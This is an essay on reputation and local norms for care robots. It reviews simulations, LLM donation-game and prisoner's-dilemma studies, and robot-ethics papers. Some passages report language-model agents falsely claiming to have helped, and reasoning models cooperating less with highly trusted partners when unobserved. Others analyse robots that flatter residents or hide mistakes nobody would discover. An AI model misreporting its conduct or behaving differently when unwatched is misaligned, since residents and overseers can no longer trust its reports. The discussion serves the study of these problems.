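The Italian social scientist Rosaria Conte studied reputation by simulating small societies. In *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) put agents on a grid with scattered food. Agents gained strength by eating and lost it by moving and fighting. The norm was to leave others alone while they ate their own food. Average strength was 5,585 when everyone followed the norm, 4,727 when everyone attacked only agents no stronger than themselves, and 4,287 when everyone attacked indiscriminately.

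The norm followers did much worse when they had to share the grid with cheats. Each one remembered which agents had broken the norm and stopped sparing them, but the cheats still averaged 5,973 to the norm followers' 3,764. When norm followers could also warn their neighbours, Castelfranchi and colleagues found that the cheats averaged 4,968 and the norm followers 4,734. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. Without warnings, every norm follower had to find out about each cheat for itself, and did worse as a result. A care robot could spare residents similar losses if it learned from one of them that Carl keeps what he borrows.

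Sabater, Paolucci and Conte (2006), in *Repage*, distinguish two things that people usually call reputation. An image is an agent's own opinion of someone, while a reputation, in their narrower sense, is a belief about what people say. Anna may think the robot is honest and still know that others call it a thief. Repage, a program for choosing trading partners, stores both and gives more weight to its own experience. It also rates the same agent separately as a seller and as a source of information, because someone who pays their debts may still pass on unreliable information. People can repeat what others say without vouching for it, so a rumour can spread through a care home even if most residents don't believe it.

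*Reputation in Artificial Societies*, Squazzoni's review of Conte and Paolucci's 2002 book of the same name, describes a later simulation in which undeserved good reputations helped cheats a lot, while undeserved bad ones did norm followers less harm. Conte and Paolucci concluded that agents should pass on bad news even when it is uncertain, but good news only when it is certain. I think this would be a terrible rule for a care robot. The simulation compares group averages, but a resident whom the robot wrongly calls a thief may lose her friends, and the robot could have checked with a nurse first.

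### Learning that a good name pays

An agent can also learn to protect its reputation if others help it only when that reputation is good. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, using agents that play the donation game. Each agent is labelled good if it helped last time and bad if it refused.

The algorithms in Neto and colleagues' simulations ignored the effect of one game on the next, which made cooperation hard to discover. Geng and colleagues used Q-learning, which values a choice by what it earns immediately plus what the agent can expect from the situation it leads to. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Helping costs something now but brings its reward only in the next game, so the earlier condition for indirect reciprocity, q > c/b, becomes

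γq > c/b.

Here q is the probability that a partner sees the label. If helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 4, an agent with a γ of 0.9 has reason to help when partners see its label more than about 28% of the time. With a γ of 0.5, they must see it more than half the time. With a γ of 0.25 or less, the agent has no reason to help even if partners always see its label. In the simulations, agents that had been refusing everyone learned to help partners with good labels. But Geng and colleagues had made every agent refuse partners with bad labels, so the agents had to learn only half of the rule.

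A language model can infer the value of a good reputation from the description of a game. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instructed agents based on eight models to pursue their own long-term interest in a donation game. No pair met twice, and only the donor and recipient saw what the donor did. In one version, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no fixed end.

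| Model | Type | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not reasoning | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

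These are averages of only five runs, and the last two models varied a lot from run to run. Still, gossip made a large difference to every model. When two agents always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest, agents based on most of the models still did better than those two. They compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping the pair.

Cooperative agents generated explanations that helping would improve their reputation and bring them help later. That motive requires future rounds. If the last round is known in advance, an agent loses nothing by refusing to help in it. It then loses nothing by refusing in the round before, and so on back to the first. In games with a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when there was gossip. Some of the chat models kept helping, which is a mistake in the game but is what Anna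 would want. A robot motivated only by reputation would have little reason to behave well in the week before the care home returned it to its maker.

### A reward for keeping up with the group

Residents can't punish a care robot by refusing to fetch it a blanket, because it doesn't need one. A designer who wanted the robot to value a good reputation would have to make that part of its reward. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents in a simple video game called Clean Up. Each of the five players earns a point for every apple they pick. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution. Players can't clean the river and pick apples at the same time, so each would prefer that the others clean it.

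Each agent's reward was its apples plus a reputation term:

−α × max(average cleaning − own cleaning, 0) − β × max(own cleaning − average cleaning, 0).

α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β was between 0.16 and 0.20. With midrange values, an agent loses 5.4 points if it cleans 2 units less than the group's average and 0.36 points if it cleans 2 units more. The smaller loss represents a dislike of being taken advantage of.

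Hughes and colleagues compared 120 people with the same number of learning agents. In the first condition, players had different colours and could see how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the second, a player's rivals all looked alike and their contributions were hidden. Both people and agents cleaned more and collected more apples when they could tell each other apart. They also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories.

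Knowing who is who makes it easier to take turns, so people in the experiment may not have been protecting their reputations. Hughes and colleagues don't claim that reputation must be the explanation. The similarity of the agents is even weaker evidence for it, because in the anonymous condition the researchers scrambled the figures from which the agents calculated their reputation term.

The formula penalises an agent for doing less than the others, so an agent that doesn't clean gets no penalty if nobody else cleans either. In the home where staff take blankets from residents with dementia, a robot using this formula could join in without penalty, and would lose a little reward for walking to the store room instead. The formula does have one advantage over a simple reward for praise: its reputation term is never above zero, so the agent can't gain reward by seeking admiration.

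### With and without an onlooker

If a robot values its reputation, its behavior may depend on who is watching. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open language models in single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, each model saw its partner's public score and a short history of the partner's past choices. In half of the trials, the researchers told the model that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that nobody would.

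The models used their partners' reputations. The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and the two instruction-tuned models, which are trained mainly to follow instructions, did so 37 points more often. Being observed had a smaller effect, raising cooperation by 11.6 points in the reasoning models and 3.9 points in the instruction-tuned ones. In private, the reasoning models sometimes cooperated less often with partners who had the highest possible score than with partners one point below it. Jung and colleagues see this as a tendency to exploit very trustworthy partners when the models' own reputation is not at risk. The dip was small, but it could matter in a care home, where the most trusting residents are often the least able to defend themselves.

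Larger models may behave differently. Jung and colleagues also conclude that a brief reminder about future reputation can restore cooperation in reasoning models. But the reminder they tested was that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score. It didn't mention reputation, and they tested it in repeated games without public records.

The blanket planner shows how a concern for reputation can make a robot behave worse in private. Suppose Anna is so cold that each minute of delay subtracts 4 points, and Ben will agree if the robot wakes him. In the table, a designer tries to discourage the robot from taking the blanket, either by subtracting 3 points if somebody sees the robot take it or by raising the penalty for taking it from 8 to 11.

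| Plan | Original planner | Reputation penalty, onlooker present | Reputation penalty, nobody there | Higher penalty for taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take Ben's blanket | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Wake Ben and ask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the store room | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| The robot's choice | Take it | Wake Ben | Take it | Wake Ben |

The higher penalty for taking the blanket protects Ben all afternoon, while the reputation penalty protects him only when the third resident is in the room. If the designer thinks taking the blanket is wrong, it makes sense to reflect that in the penalty for taking it.

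A robot can still have good reasons to act differently in front of an onlooker. If the onlooker worries about her own things, that worry harms her whether or not it hurts the robot's reputation, so the robot should explain itself to her. If nobody else is awake, it can't explain itself until Ben wakes up. It should respect Ben's property just as much after the onlooker leaves.

### What predicting blame is good for

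The best argument for giving a robot some understanding of its reputation is that people notice harms it has missed. In the earlier case where a minute's delay subtracts only 1 point, the robot is 60% sure that the blanket belongs to the home. Taking it scores 10 − 0.4 × 8, or 6.8, more than the 6 points for going to the store room. As the robot reaches for the blanket, the third resident frowns. If she would frown 80% of the time when the blanket was Ben's and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the chance that it is Ben's rises from 40% to about 84%. Taking it now scores only about 3.3, so the robot should go to the store room.

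Her frown is useful to the robot even if it doesn't want her approval, because she knows more about the blankets than it does. If she looks unconcerned, the chance that the blanket is Ben's falls to about 13%, and the robot can take it with more confidence.

When nobody is there, the robot can imagine how a resident would react if she found out. This is less informative than a real reaction, since the imagined resident knows only what the robot knows about the blanket. But it may alert the robot to a consequence it hadn't considered, such as Ben waking up cold or others becoming afraid to leave their things on a chair. If a robot has learned that people object to an action but not why, it has a reason to look for a harm it may have overlooked.

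A robot shouldn't always give way when people object to what it does. Their disapproval is evidence that something is wrong, but it can itself be mistaken. If the residents dislike Carl, they may disapprove when the robot brings him a blanket, even though their dislike doesn't make him any less cold.

### Flattery and hidden mistakes

A robot that values approval for its own sake has a reason to seek it in ways other than behaving well. If Anna asks whether Ben minded lending his blanket, "not at all" will please her more than "he was quite annoyed". If she insists that she has taken her tablets, agreeing will please her more than checking. This flattery is small, but it means she can no longer rely on the robot to tell her what is going on.

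A robot that cared only about approval would also have a reason to hide mistakes. Suppose it has taken Ben's blanket by accident. Admitting this would lower its approval by 3 points, and being found out later would lower it by 10. The robot would keep quiet unless it thought the chance of discovery was above 30%. The care home could encourage honesty by treating admitted mistakes leniently. If an admission lowered approval by only 1 point, the robot would admit the mistake whenever it thought the chance of discovery was above 10%. But as long as admitting a mistake lowered its approval at all, the robot would still hide mistakes that nobody was likely to discover.

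There is experimental evidence for this worry. In an extension of their gossip experiment, Zhu and colleagues let donors report on their own conduct. Agents based on the stronger reasoning models mostly cooperated and told the truth. Some based on weaker models refused to help and then claimed to have helped, although this lowered their long-term payoffs. Lying was a bad strategy in that game because the recipient could contradict the donor, but a resident with dementia may be unable to contradict a robot.

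The care home could keep a public record of the robot's conduct without making the robot care about it. Anna could look at the record before deciding whether to let the robot into her room, as she might check a lift's safety certificate. People could then choose whom to rely on, which is the main social benefit of reputation, and the record would give the robot no motive to mislead them. Whoever keeps the record needs to compile it from the robot's logs and from witnesses, not from the robot's own account.

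Ratings alone would make a poor record. Sabater and colleagues note that eBay ratings are excessively positive, and describe a "courtesy equilibrium" in which users are nice to each other and the ratings lose much of their power to deter fraud. Anna has even more reason to be courteous if she thinks she may need the robot tomorrow. A more useful record would include what the robot did, how often residents complained and whether anyone fixed the problem. Residents would also need a real choice. If the home has only one robot and too few nurses, a record showing that Anna shouldn't trust the robot doesn't help her much, and the manager who renews the lease needs to read it most.

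### What a bad name can do to a robot

As far as anyone knows, a robot doesn't suffer from having a bad reputation. Residents may send it back to its charging station for the afternoon, but this punishes the robot only if its designer has given it a reward for working.

A robot can also escape its past more easily than a person can. Sabater and colleagues write that eBay sellers with a bad reputation stay out of the market until they decide to change identity. A robot's owner could repaint it, rename it and move it to another floor. Geng and colleagues' condition suggests how much this could matter. If γ is 0.9 and partners see a robot's label half the time, γq is 0.45. That is above a cost-benefit ratio of 0.25, so the robot gains more by helping than by refusing. If someone wiped half of all bad labels before the next game, the expected loss from a bad label would halve, equivalent to a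 γq of 0.225, and the robot would gain more by refusing.

A robot's software can also change while its appearance stays the same. Ten years of good conduct tell people a lot about a nurse, but an overnight update could make a robot's record useless for predicting what it will do. A public record should therefore name the software version as well as the machine. It should also combine reports about robots that run the same program. If one of 500 such robots takes a sleeping resident's blanket, it would be reasonable to watch the other 499, though unfair to blame them.

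Suppose a resident thinks there is a 5% chance that this program makes robots take blankets 80% of the time when they have the opportunity. If it doesn't, they take one by mistake 2% of the time. After she sees one robot take a blanket, the chance that the program is at fault rises to about 68%. That figure applies to every robot running the program, including one she has never met. She learns much less about a robot from another company.

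It isn't clear whether residents would draw this distinction. Conte and Paolucci call the spread of a reputation from one agent to others "contagion" or "prejudice". Squazzoni says they left it for later studies, so their simulations don't show how far a reputation spreads in this way. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, students could learn only about machines in general, but each met just one kind of agent, so the results don't show how a single bad machine affects trust in the good ones. A care home could test this by letting residents see one robot take a blanket, with the agreement of the blanket's owner, and then offering them help from an identical robot, a different model or a nurse.

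If contagion is strong, most of the loss falls on the people behind the robot. The maker may lose sales of all 500 copies, and the care home may lose residents. Unlike the robot, the maker and the care home can change its software, its duties or the number of blankets in the common room. A bad reputation can therefore prompt useful changes even if the robot has no stake in it, provided that people know whose robot it is. But the maker also has motives to flatter and conceal. If it loses sales whenever an incident becomes public, it has a reason to report fewer incidents, so it shouldn't be the only one keeping the record.

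### Is a reliable robot responsible?

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues against holding only the maker and the care home responsible, even if they bear the loss. The argument starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that being a responsible agent means being a suitable target for practices such as praise, blame and resentment. Gogoshin then asks what people respond to when they engage in these practices. People can't see each other's motives, and they seldom ask why someone has done the right thing. A visitor who leaves Ben's blanket alone to impress the third resident escapes blame just as surely as one who respects Ben.

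Blame also works largely by hurting the wrongdoer, who then has a reason to behave better next time, but that reason may be fear of disapproval rather than concern for Ben. Gogoshin concludes that practices like blame reflect and produce reliable behaviour, not moral insight. On this view, any agent that can reliably meet its society's moral expectations, including a robot, is responsible enough to belong to the moral community, since demanding more would exclude many people who already belong.

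Critics reply that whoever is blamed is expected to respond. On one view that Gogoshin discusses, taking blame seriously means feeling guilty and making amends to express that guilt. A robot can bring back the blanket and apologise, but it can't feel guilty, and Ben may find it hard to forgive something that isn't sorry. Philosophers have called the result a "blame vacuum", and warn that people may fill it by picking a scapegoat, such as a nurse who was merely in the building.

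Gogoshin accepts that robots can't do everything we want from those we hold to account, but denies that this rules out their being responsible. Someone can be responsible for an act even if there is no point in blaming them. Some people, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder, also can't respond as their victims want, but we don't expel them from the moral community. Gogoshin proposes that when such people or robots do wrong, institutions should help the victims and take on the obligations that the wrongdoer can't meet.

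I think the comparison with people in difficulty proves less than Gogoshin needs. We keep them in the community because they can suffer and have claims on our help, not because they behave reliably, which they often don't. Nobody has shown that a robot can suffer or has such claims. Gogoshin allows that we could add sentience as a further condition of membership.

Reliability is also an awkward test because people mostly ask who is responsible when something has gone wrong. If the robot takes blankets every afternoon, it lacks the capacity that Gogoshin requires, so it isn't responsible. If it takes only one in ten years, it may well be responsible, but that doesn't help Ben if the blanket is lost. In both cases he needs someone who can replace the blanket and make sure the robot doesn't take another.

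Reliable norm-following is a good reason to let a robot work in the common room. It can even support holding the robot responsible in a limited way, by requiring it to return what it took, report accurately what happened and not do it again. But the care home should answer to Ben for putting the robot there, and the maker should correct the fault in every copy. If Ben's daughter knitted the blanket, he may also want someone to feel sorry, which a person will have to do.

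## What goes wrong when robots follow or enforce local norms?

A robot can follow every norm of its care home and still treat people badly, for example by joining staff who take blankets from residents with dementia. Coggins and Steinert describe seven ways norm-following robots can go wrong: norm biases, paternalism, the tyranny of the majority, pluralistic ignorance, paths of least resistance, outdated norms and robot-induced norm change. They support these with research on people and imagined examples of robots, which show that the problems could happen but not how often they do. Most of the remedies reduce one problem but make another worse.

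### Whose norms does the robot learn?

People seldom notice their own group's norms until they meet someone who doesn't share them. Coggins and Steinert imagine a western European company that asks people in the service industry how a receptionist should behave. Most of the people it asks are Christian or irreligious and expect visitors to uncover their faces indoors. The company's robot therefore asks everyone to take off scarves and sunglasses, including Muslim women who cover their faces for religious reasons. (Coggins and Steinert write of the hijab, which normally leaves the face visible, but the example works for the niqab.) A human receptionist could make the same mistake, but every robot running the same program would make it.

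Consulting the people whom designers tend to forget would probably catch the rule about faces, because any woman who covers her face would object immediately. Consultation helps less when groups want incompatible things. If some visitors think the robot should greet the oldest person first and others think it should greet whoever arrived first, the company still has to choose.

The people who choose a robot's norms may also impose on others what they think is good for them, which is paternalism. Coggins and Steinert give a mild example, a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, and a more serious one, a medical robot that tells patients to lose weight without consulting them. But a rule isn't paternalistic just because a user dislikes it. If a robot refuses to take Ben's blanket for Anna, it isn't being paternalistic toward Anna, because the refusal is meant to protect Ben.

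Paternalism is also easier to accept when it is open. Arnold and Scheutz's *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* describes work with occupational therapists on a vehicle for young patients. A child would like the vehicle to avoid obstacles by itself, but it doesn't, so that the child learns to steer. The child can understand this arrangement, so it needn't involve deception.

Letting users choose the norms reduces paternalism but allows majorities to impose norms on minorities. If 51 of 100 residents want the robot to shake hands with everyone, a simple vote gives the other 49 a greeting they dislike, and one that spreads germs, as Coggins and Steinert point out. Requiring a larger majority, such as 80 residents, to change a rule would let 21 keep a bad rule in force against the other 79. No voting system helps much if most of the voters are prejudiced.

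Many norms don't need a vote, though. The robot can shake hands with residents who offer theirs and leave the others alone, since one person's handshake doesn't affect anyone else. It can't adapt to each resident this way in the corridor, where everyone relies on the same rule. When a shared rule is needed, the home should check how much it would harm the residents who voted against it. Keeping right is almost no trouble for people who voted for left, but a rule that the television stays on until midnight could keep a light sleeper awake.

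### Rules that people follow but don't want

A group can also keep a norm that most of its members privately reject, because each thinks the others support it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. Coggins and Steinert cite research by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who found that many college students disliked binge drinking but joined in because they thought their dislike was unusual.

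Suppose 20 residents watch the evening news in silence. Fourteen would rather chat, but each of them thinks most of the others want silence, so nobody speaks. A robot that learns from what people do sees all 20 stay silent, so it stops talking during the news too.

One of the fourteen thinks it 60% likely that most residents want silence. She assumes that the robot knows what residents want, and that it would keep quiet 90% of the time if most wanted silence and half the time otherwise. When it keeps quiet, she becomes 73% sure. She should stay at 60%, because the robot copied the residents' behaviour and would have kept quiet either way. A second robot would now see 21 compliers instead of 20.

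Coggins and Steinert suggest using focus groups to ask whether people really endorse a norm. But a resident who is afraid to talk during the news may be just as afraid to complain about the silence in front of the group. A secret ballot would be better, if residents trust it. If only half of the fourteen who don't want silence answer honestly, the other seven join the six who do, and the home will find 65% support for a rule that 30% want. The robot shouldn't collect the votes, since residents may suspect that it records who said what. Even an honest ballot would still let the majority outvote the six who want to hear the news.

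Sometimes people openly agree that a norm is bad but keep following it from habit. Coggins and Steinert call this a path of least resistance, a term they take from the sociologist Alan Johnson. They describe a company where nearly everyone believes that male and female leaders deserve equal respect, yet staff still listen less carefully to women. If asked how a robot should sound, the staff might recommend a masculine voice for one that gives instructions and a feminine voice for one that looks after people.

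A secret ballot wouldn't reveal the problem, because the staff sincerely prefer those voices. Managers could give the instructing robot a feminine voice anyway, but they would be overriding the staff's choice, and some staff would find the voice irritating without realising why. If voices were assigned at random, nobody would have to pick them, and across many robots no job would have a typical voice. With only two robots, however, there is a one-in-four chance of getting the stereotyped pair.

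### Norms that change

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many Europeans stopped shaking hands within a few weeks. A robot that had learned to offer its hand would then have become a health hazard. Coggins and Steinert also mention a technique that trains artificial agents on children's stories, which may contain parenting norms that people have since abandoned. They suggest continually retraining robots on newer material.

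A robot can struggle to tell when a norm is dying, because the first people to abandon it look just like people who are breaking it. Suppose residents break a living norm 10% of the time and a dying one 50% of the time, and the robot considers the last ten occasions when the norm applied. If it drops a norm after three or more breaches, it will wrongly drop a living norm about 7% of the time and recognise a dying one about 95% of the time. If it waits for six breaches, it will almost never drop a living norm, but it will recognise a dying one only about 38% of the time.

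A robot that updates quickly is also easy to corrupt. A few residents who kept taking other people's blankets could teach it that blankets are shared. When staff know that a norm has changed, they should tell the robot directly, as they could have done about handshakes.

Robots can also change norms. Coggins and Steinert point out that patients with a nurse-like robot would have to learn not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses would have to learn not to leave patients alone with it for too long. They also discuss Sherry Turkle's worry that lonely people will come to accept simulated care as good enough. On manners, they report that some regular users of voice assistants develop speech habits that sound rude. They also cite a 2019 YouGov survey in which more than half of users said they were rude to their assistants, though the survey does not show that those users became ruder to people.

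A maker could build a robot that waits for the word "please", but that would be as paternalistic as ignoring people who swear. Not all the changes that robots bring are losses. A care home resident who was embarrassed to ring for a nurse at night may be glad to ask a robot instead. After six months, the home could ask residents whether they still see the nurses as much as they want, and withdraw the robot if they don't, though some may depend on it by then.

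### Questions that imply consent

A robot can also influence norms by what it says. Robots usually ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguous phrase, before checking whether the request is acceptable. If Anna tells the robot to take a blanket from someone who is asleep, and it asks "Ben's or Carl's?", it sounds willing to take either. If it then refuses to take Ben's, it may still seem willing to take Carl's.

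Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested the effect of such questions on 58 Americans, who watched videos of the humanoid robot Pepper in a laboratory. Participants first rated how permissible it would be for Pepper to knock over one of the computers, giving an average of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Half then watched a person tell Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper ask whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The others watched the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over".

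When participants rated the action again, those who had heard the question about knocking over a computer raised their ratings by about one standard deviation more than the others did. Their estimates of how permissible Pepper thought the action was also rose by about one standard deviation more.

Participants may have concluded that the computers weren't important after all, rather than that it was acceptable to damage important equipment. The person's request alone could also have changed their minds, since no participant heard it without Pepper's question.

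*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes a program that simulates every likely meaning of a request before the robot replies and rules out any that are forbidden or impossible. If several meanings remain, the robot asks about those. If one remains, it states its assumption and acts on it. If none remains, it explains why it can't comply. If someone asked for "the blanket" when one was on Ben's chair and another belonged to the home, the robot would bring the home's.

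In one experiment, 80 people watched a video in which an office worker asks Pepper to steal "the cash box", although there are two. Pepper either asked which one or said that it couldn't steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who heard the refusal rated the theft as less permissible. The data were about 19 times more likely if the refusal lowered these ratings than if it made no difference. Everyone heard the same request, so the difference must have come from Pepper's reply. But Pepper replied in every version, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal may have strengthened it. Neither experiment tested whether the effect lasts or changes what people do.

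### How harshly should a robot object?

A person can earn trust by punishing wrongdoers, but a robot that scolds may just annoy people. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, showed 58 people videos of the robot Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks Pepper either for a hint on how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper replies with a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke that ends "It's wrong!" Each participant watched all four combinations of request and reply.

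The rebuke seemed about right for the wallet but much too harsh for the hint. The mild question seemed about right for the hint and, on weak evidence, too soft for the wallet. Only the rebuke about the hint clearly made people like Pepper less. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot should err on the gentle side.

Likeability is a poor basis for choosing a reply when someone else could be harmed, since the wallet's owner would presumably care more about whether the reply worked. But the experiment found no sign that harshness worked better. Participants' views of how serious the request was, and whether Pepper could permissibly comply, didn't depend on which reply they heard. Both replies expressed disapproval, which may be why neither had the effect that the clarification question seems to have had. The experiment couldn't show whether either reply would make a real student put the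 wallet down.

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation*, tried to express the right degree of harshness mathematically. They add the moral benefit of a remark to its social value, which is negative because the remark embarrasses the person who broke the norm. For each listener, the moral benefit is

|Sₐ − Sᵢ| − |Sₐ − S꜀|,

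where Sₐ is how serious the breach really is, Sᵢ is how serious the listener thinks it is, and S꜀ is how serious the remark makes it sound. The formula treats listeners as believing whatever the remark conveys, so the benefit is how much closer it brings them to the truth. The social cost for each listener is how much the wrongdoer cares about that listener's opinion, multiplied by how much the remark damages his image. The robot adds all of this up over everyone present, including the wrongdoer.

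Suppose Carl takes Ben's blanket. The breach is a 4 on a ten-point scale of seriousness, but Carl thinks it is a 1. A firm remark that conveys a 4 corrects his view by 3 points. If the social cost is 1 point per listener, the remark scores 2 when Carl is alone. Each onlooker who already knows how serious the breach is gains nothing from the remark and lowers the score by 1. With three such onlookers the score is −1, so the robot should wait until it can talk to Carl alone. A rebuke that made the breach sound like an 8 would have a moral benefit of 3 − 4, or −1, even in private, because Carl's view would then be wrong by 4 points instead of 3.

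That is decent advice, but Wen and Williams call their model naive and spend most of the paper on what it leaves out. The formula adds the same amount for each listener, although losing face in front of 112 people is hardly worse than losing it in front of 102. It also treats Ben as just another listener, although he might welcome the robot's support or resent having a machine speak for him. Some embarrassment may also be good for people. In Confucian ethics, for example, a sense of shame helps them improve. But a robot rewarded for embarrassing wrongdoers might look for opportunities to shame them in public.

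The assumption that listeners believe the robot is also doubtful. In the Battleship experiment, a harsher reply didn't make the request seem more serious. If robots' remarks rarely change anyone's opinion, the remarks have little moral benefit, and the formula favours saying nothing. The robot also needs a value for how serious the breach really is, and whoever sets that value has already decided whose norms count.

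Wen and Williams worry that robots could end up "norm policing", since a robot has to watch people to catch them breaking norms. Care home residents may feel less at ease in their own sitting room if a robot might comment on what they do there. The home could limit this by having the robot object when someone asks it to do something wrong, call a nurse when someone may get hurt, and otherwise leave residents to sort things out among themselves.

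### When the robot only advises

People may blame a robot for its advice even when a person makes the decision. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, the repairman in the mining dilemma asks a robot or a human assistant whether to divert the train. On a scale from 0 to 10, robots that recommended doing nothing received an average blame rating of 5.3, compared with 3.4 for humans. For advice to divert the train, the averages were 4.2 for robots and 3.3 for humans, and the evidence for a difference was inconclusive. The researchers excluded nearly 39% of the people who read about a robot because they rejected the idea of blaming one, so the robot ratings come only from people willing to blame a robot.

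The researchers asked whether a robot should recommend what people expect of robots or what would bring the least blame on the person it advises. Advice to divert the train earned more trust, but people tend to blame a human repairman more for diverting it than for leaving it alone. A person who follows the more trusted advice could therefore be blamed more.

Participants judged the advice without knowing whether the repairman had followed it, so the study can't show how they would have divided the blame afterwards. The researchers also warn that the advice people trust most may not be the most ethical, and cite evidence that people may like some moral language partly because it fits gender stereotypes.

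### Who should choose the norms?

Arnold and Scheutz ask whether a robot works for the person in front of it, the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or the wider community. They imagine a family robot that plays its maker's jingle when someone touches it and looks happy. Few families would choose that rule. Makers know best what their robots can do safely, but they also have products to sell.

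A care home can adapt a robot's norms to its own rooms and routines, and it has to answer to residents when something goes wrong. But it may choose norms for the convenience of its staff. Residents know best what they want, though those with dementia may need someone to speak for them. Wen and Williams suggest involving particular communities in the design to find out which norms they follow in different situations.

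Standards bodies could settle some questions for every home. HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, an undated survey by a working group, asks for expert help with standard terms and technical specifications for seven kinds of behaviour: distance, touch, eye movement, pointing, body movement, voice and other sounds, and timing. The survey begins by asking whether people agree with an existing definition of a humanoid robot, so the work appears to be at an early stage.

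Shared terms would help a care home compare how closely different robots approach people. But a standard that set one distance for everyone would build in the habits of the people consulted, and the survey is aimed mainly at experts, not residents. The seven categories also mostly concern manners, so they may determine how the robot hands Anna a blanket but not whose blanket it takes.

Legislators can stop a majority of residents from overriding a minority, and they can bind makers and owners who would prefer to ignore that minority. They are less suited to setting everyday rules, such as when the television goes off. The law should therefore protect what a resident needs in any home, such as control over her own belongings, and let each home and its residents decide the rest. Where possible, they should use secret ballots and allow individual exceptions. Makers should publish the norms their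 robots start with, because residents can't object to a rule they don't know about.

### Should robots make moral decisions at all?

Some critics think it is too early to discuss which norms robots should follow, because nobody has shown that robots should reason about morality at all. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examine five reasons people give for building machines with moral reasoning: preventing harm, earning public trust, preventing immoral use, creating better moral reasoners than humans, and understanding human morality better.

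None of these reasons is enough to justify every such robot. An iron that switches itself off prevents harm without moral reasoning. People may trust a robot they shouldn't, as they did when they followed a malfunctioning one in an emergency. Researchers can learn about human morality from simulations, without putting a robot in a care home. Preventing immoral use is a better reason, since a robot that refuses to steal a cash box is harder to misuse than one that obeys. But somebody wrote the rule behind that refusal, and an owner who could change it could still misuse the robot.

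The claim that machines could reason better than people requires a standard for "better". *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) acknowledges that no ethical theory is widely accepted and could simply be built into a machine, but still proposes agents that work out their obligations from moral reasons and act on those obligations. This could make a robot's decisions easier to examine, but people would still disagree about which reasons should count.

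One reply in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) argues that van Wynsberghe and Robbins have too narrow an idea of a moral agent, modelled on human beings. Engineers can define an agent broadly enough to include thermostats. Moral reasoning is then the ability to choose between alternatives under constraints that people generally regard as moral. The blanket planner already reasons morally by that standard. The reply makes such robots easier to defend but weakens two of the reasons for building them, because meeting this modest standard doesn't make a machine trustworthy or better at moral reasoning than a nurse.

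*Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* describes James Moor's classification of ethical agents. Implicit ethical agents, such as an iron, act within limits that keep them in line with moral standards. Explicit ethical agents can justify what they do and act largely on their own. Full ethical agents have human-like capacities such as free will and self-consciousness. The practical dispute is about explicit agents, because hardly anyone objects to implicit agents like the iron, and a care home doesn't need a robot with free will.

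Virtue ethicists have a different objection. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that a virtuous person acts for the right reasons, which requires a kind of experience that machines lack. A robot could therefore behave exactly like a considerate person without being considerate. Gogoshin would reply that reliable behaviour is what matters for responsibility. Even if the virtue ethicists are right, their argument is a better reason to avoid calling the robot virtuous than to stop it from doing considerate things such as fetching blankets.

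Others would have machines advise people instead of deciding for them. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes this as a significant shift in the field, and discusses a proposed adviser that would be impartial, dispassionate and consistent but would adapt to each user's values. Such an adviser could help Ben's daughter decide whether to move him to another home. It is less useful when Anna is cold and everyone else is asleep, because the robot has to do something, even if it only waits. Anna and Ben may also have different values, and the adviser would have to choose whose to adapt to.

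A care home can apply van Wynsberghe and Robbins's question to each decision separately and ask what it would gain from letting the robot decide. If the robot chooses which blanket to fetch, a nurse is saved a walk, and the robot can put the blanket back if it's the wrong one. Letting the robot decide whether a confused resident may refuse her tablets saves much less, because a nurse should see her anyway, and a wrong decision could put her in hospital.
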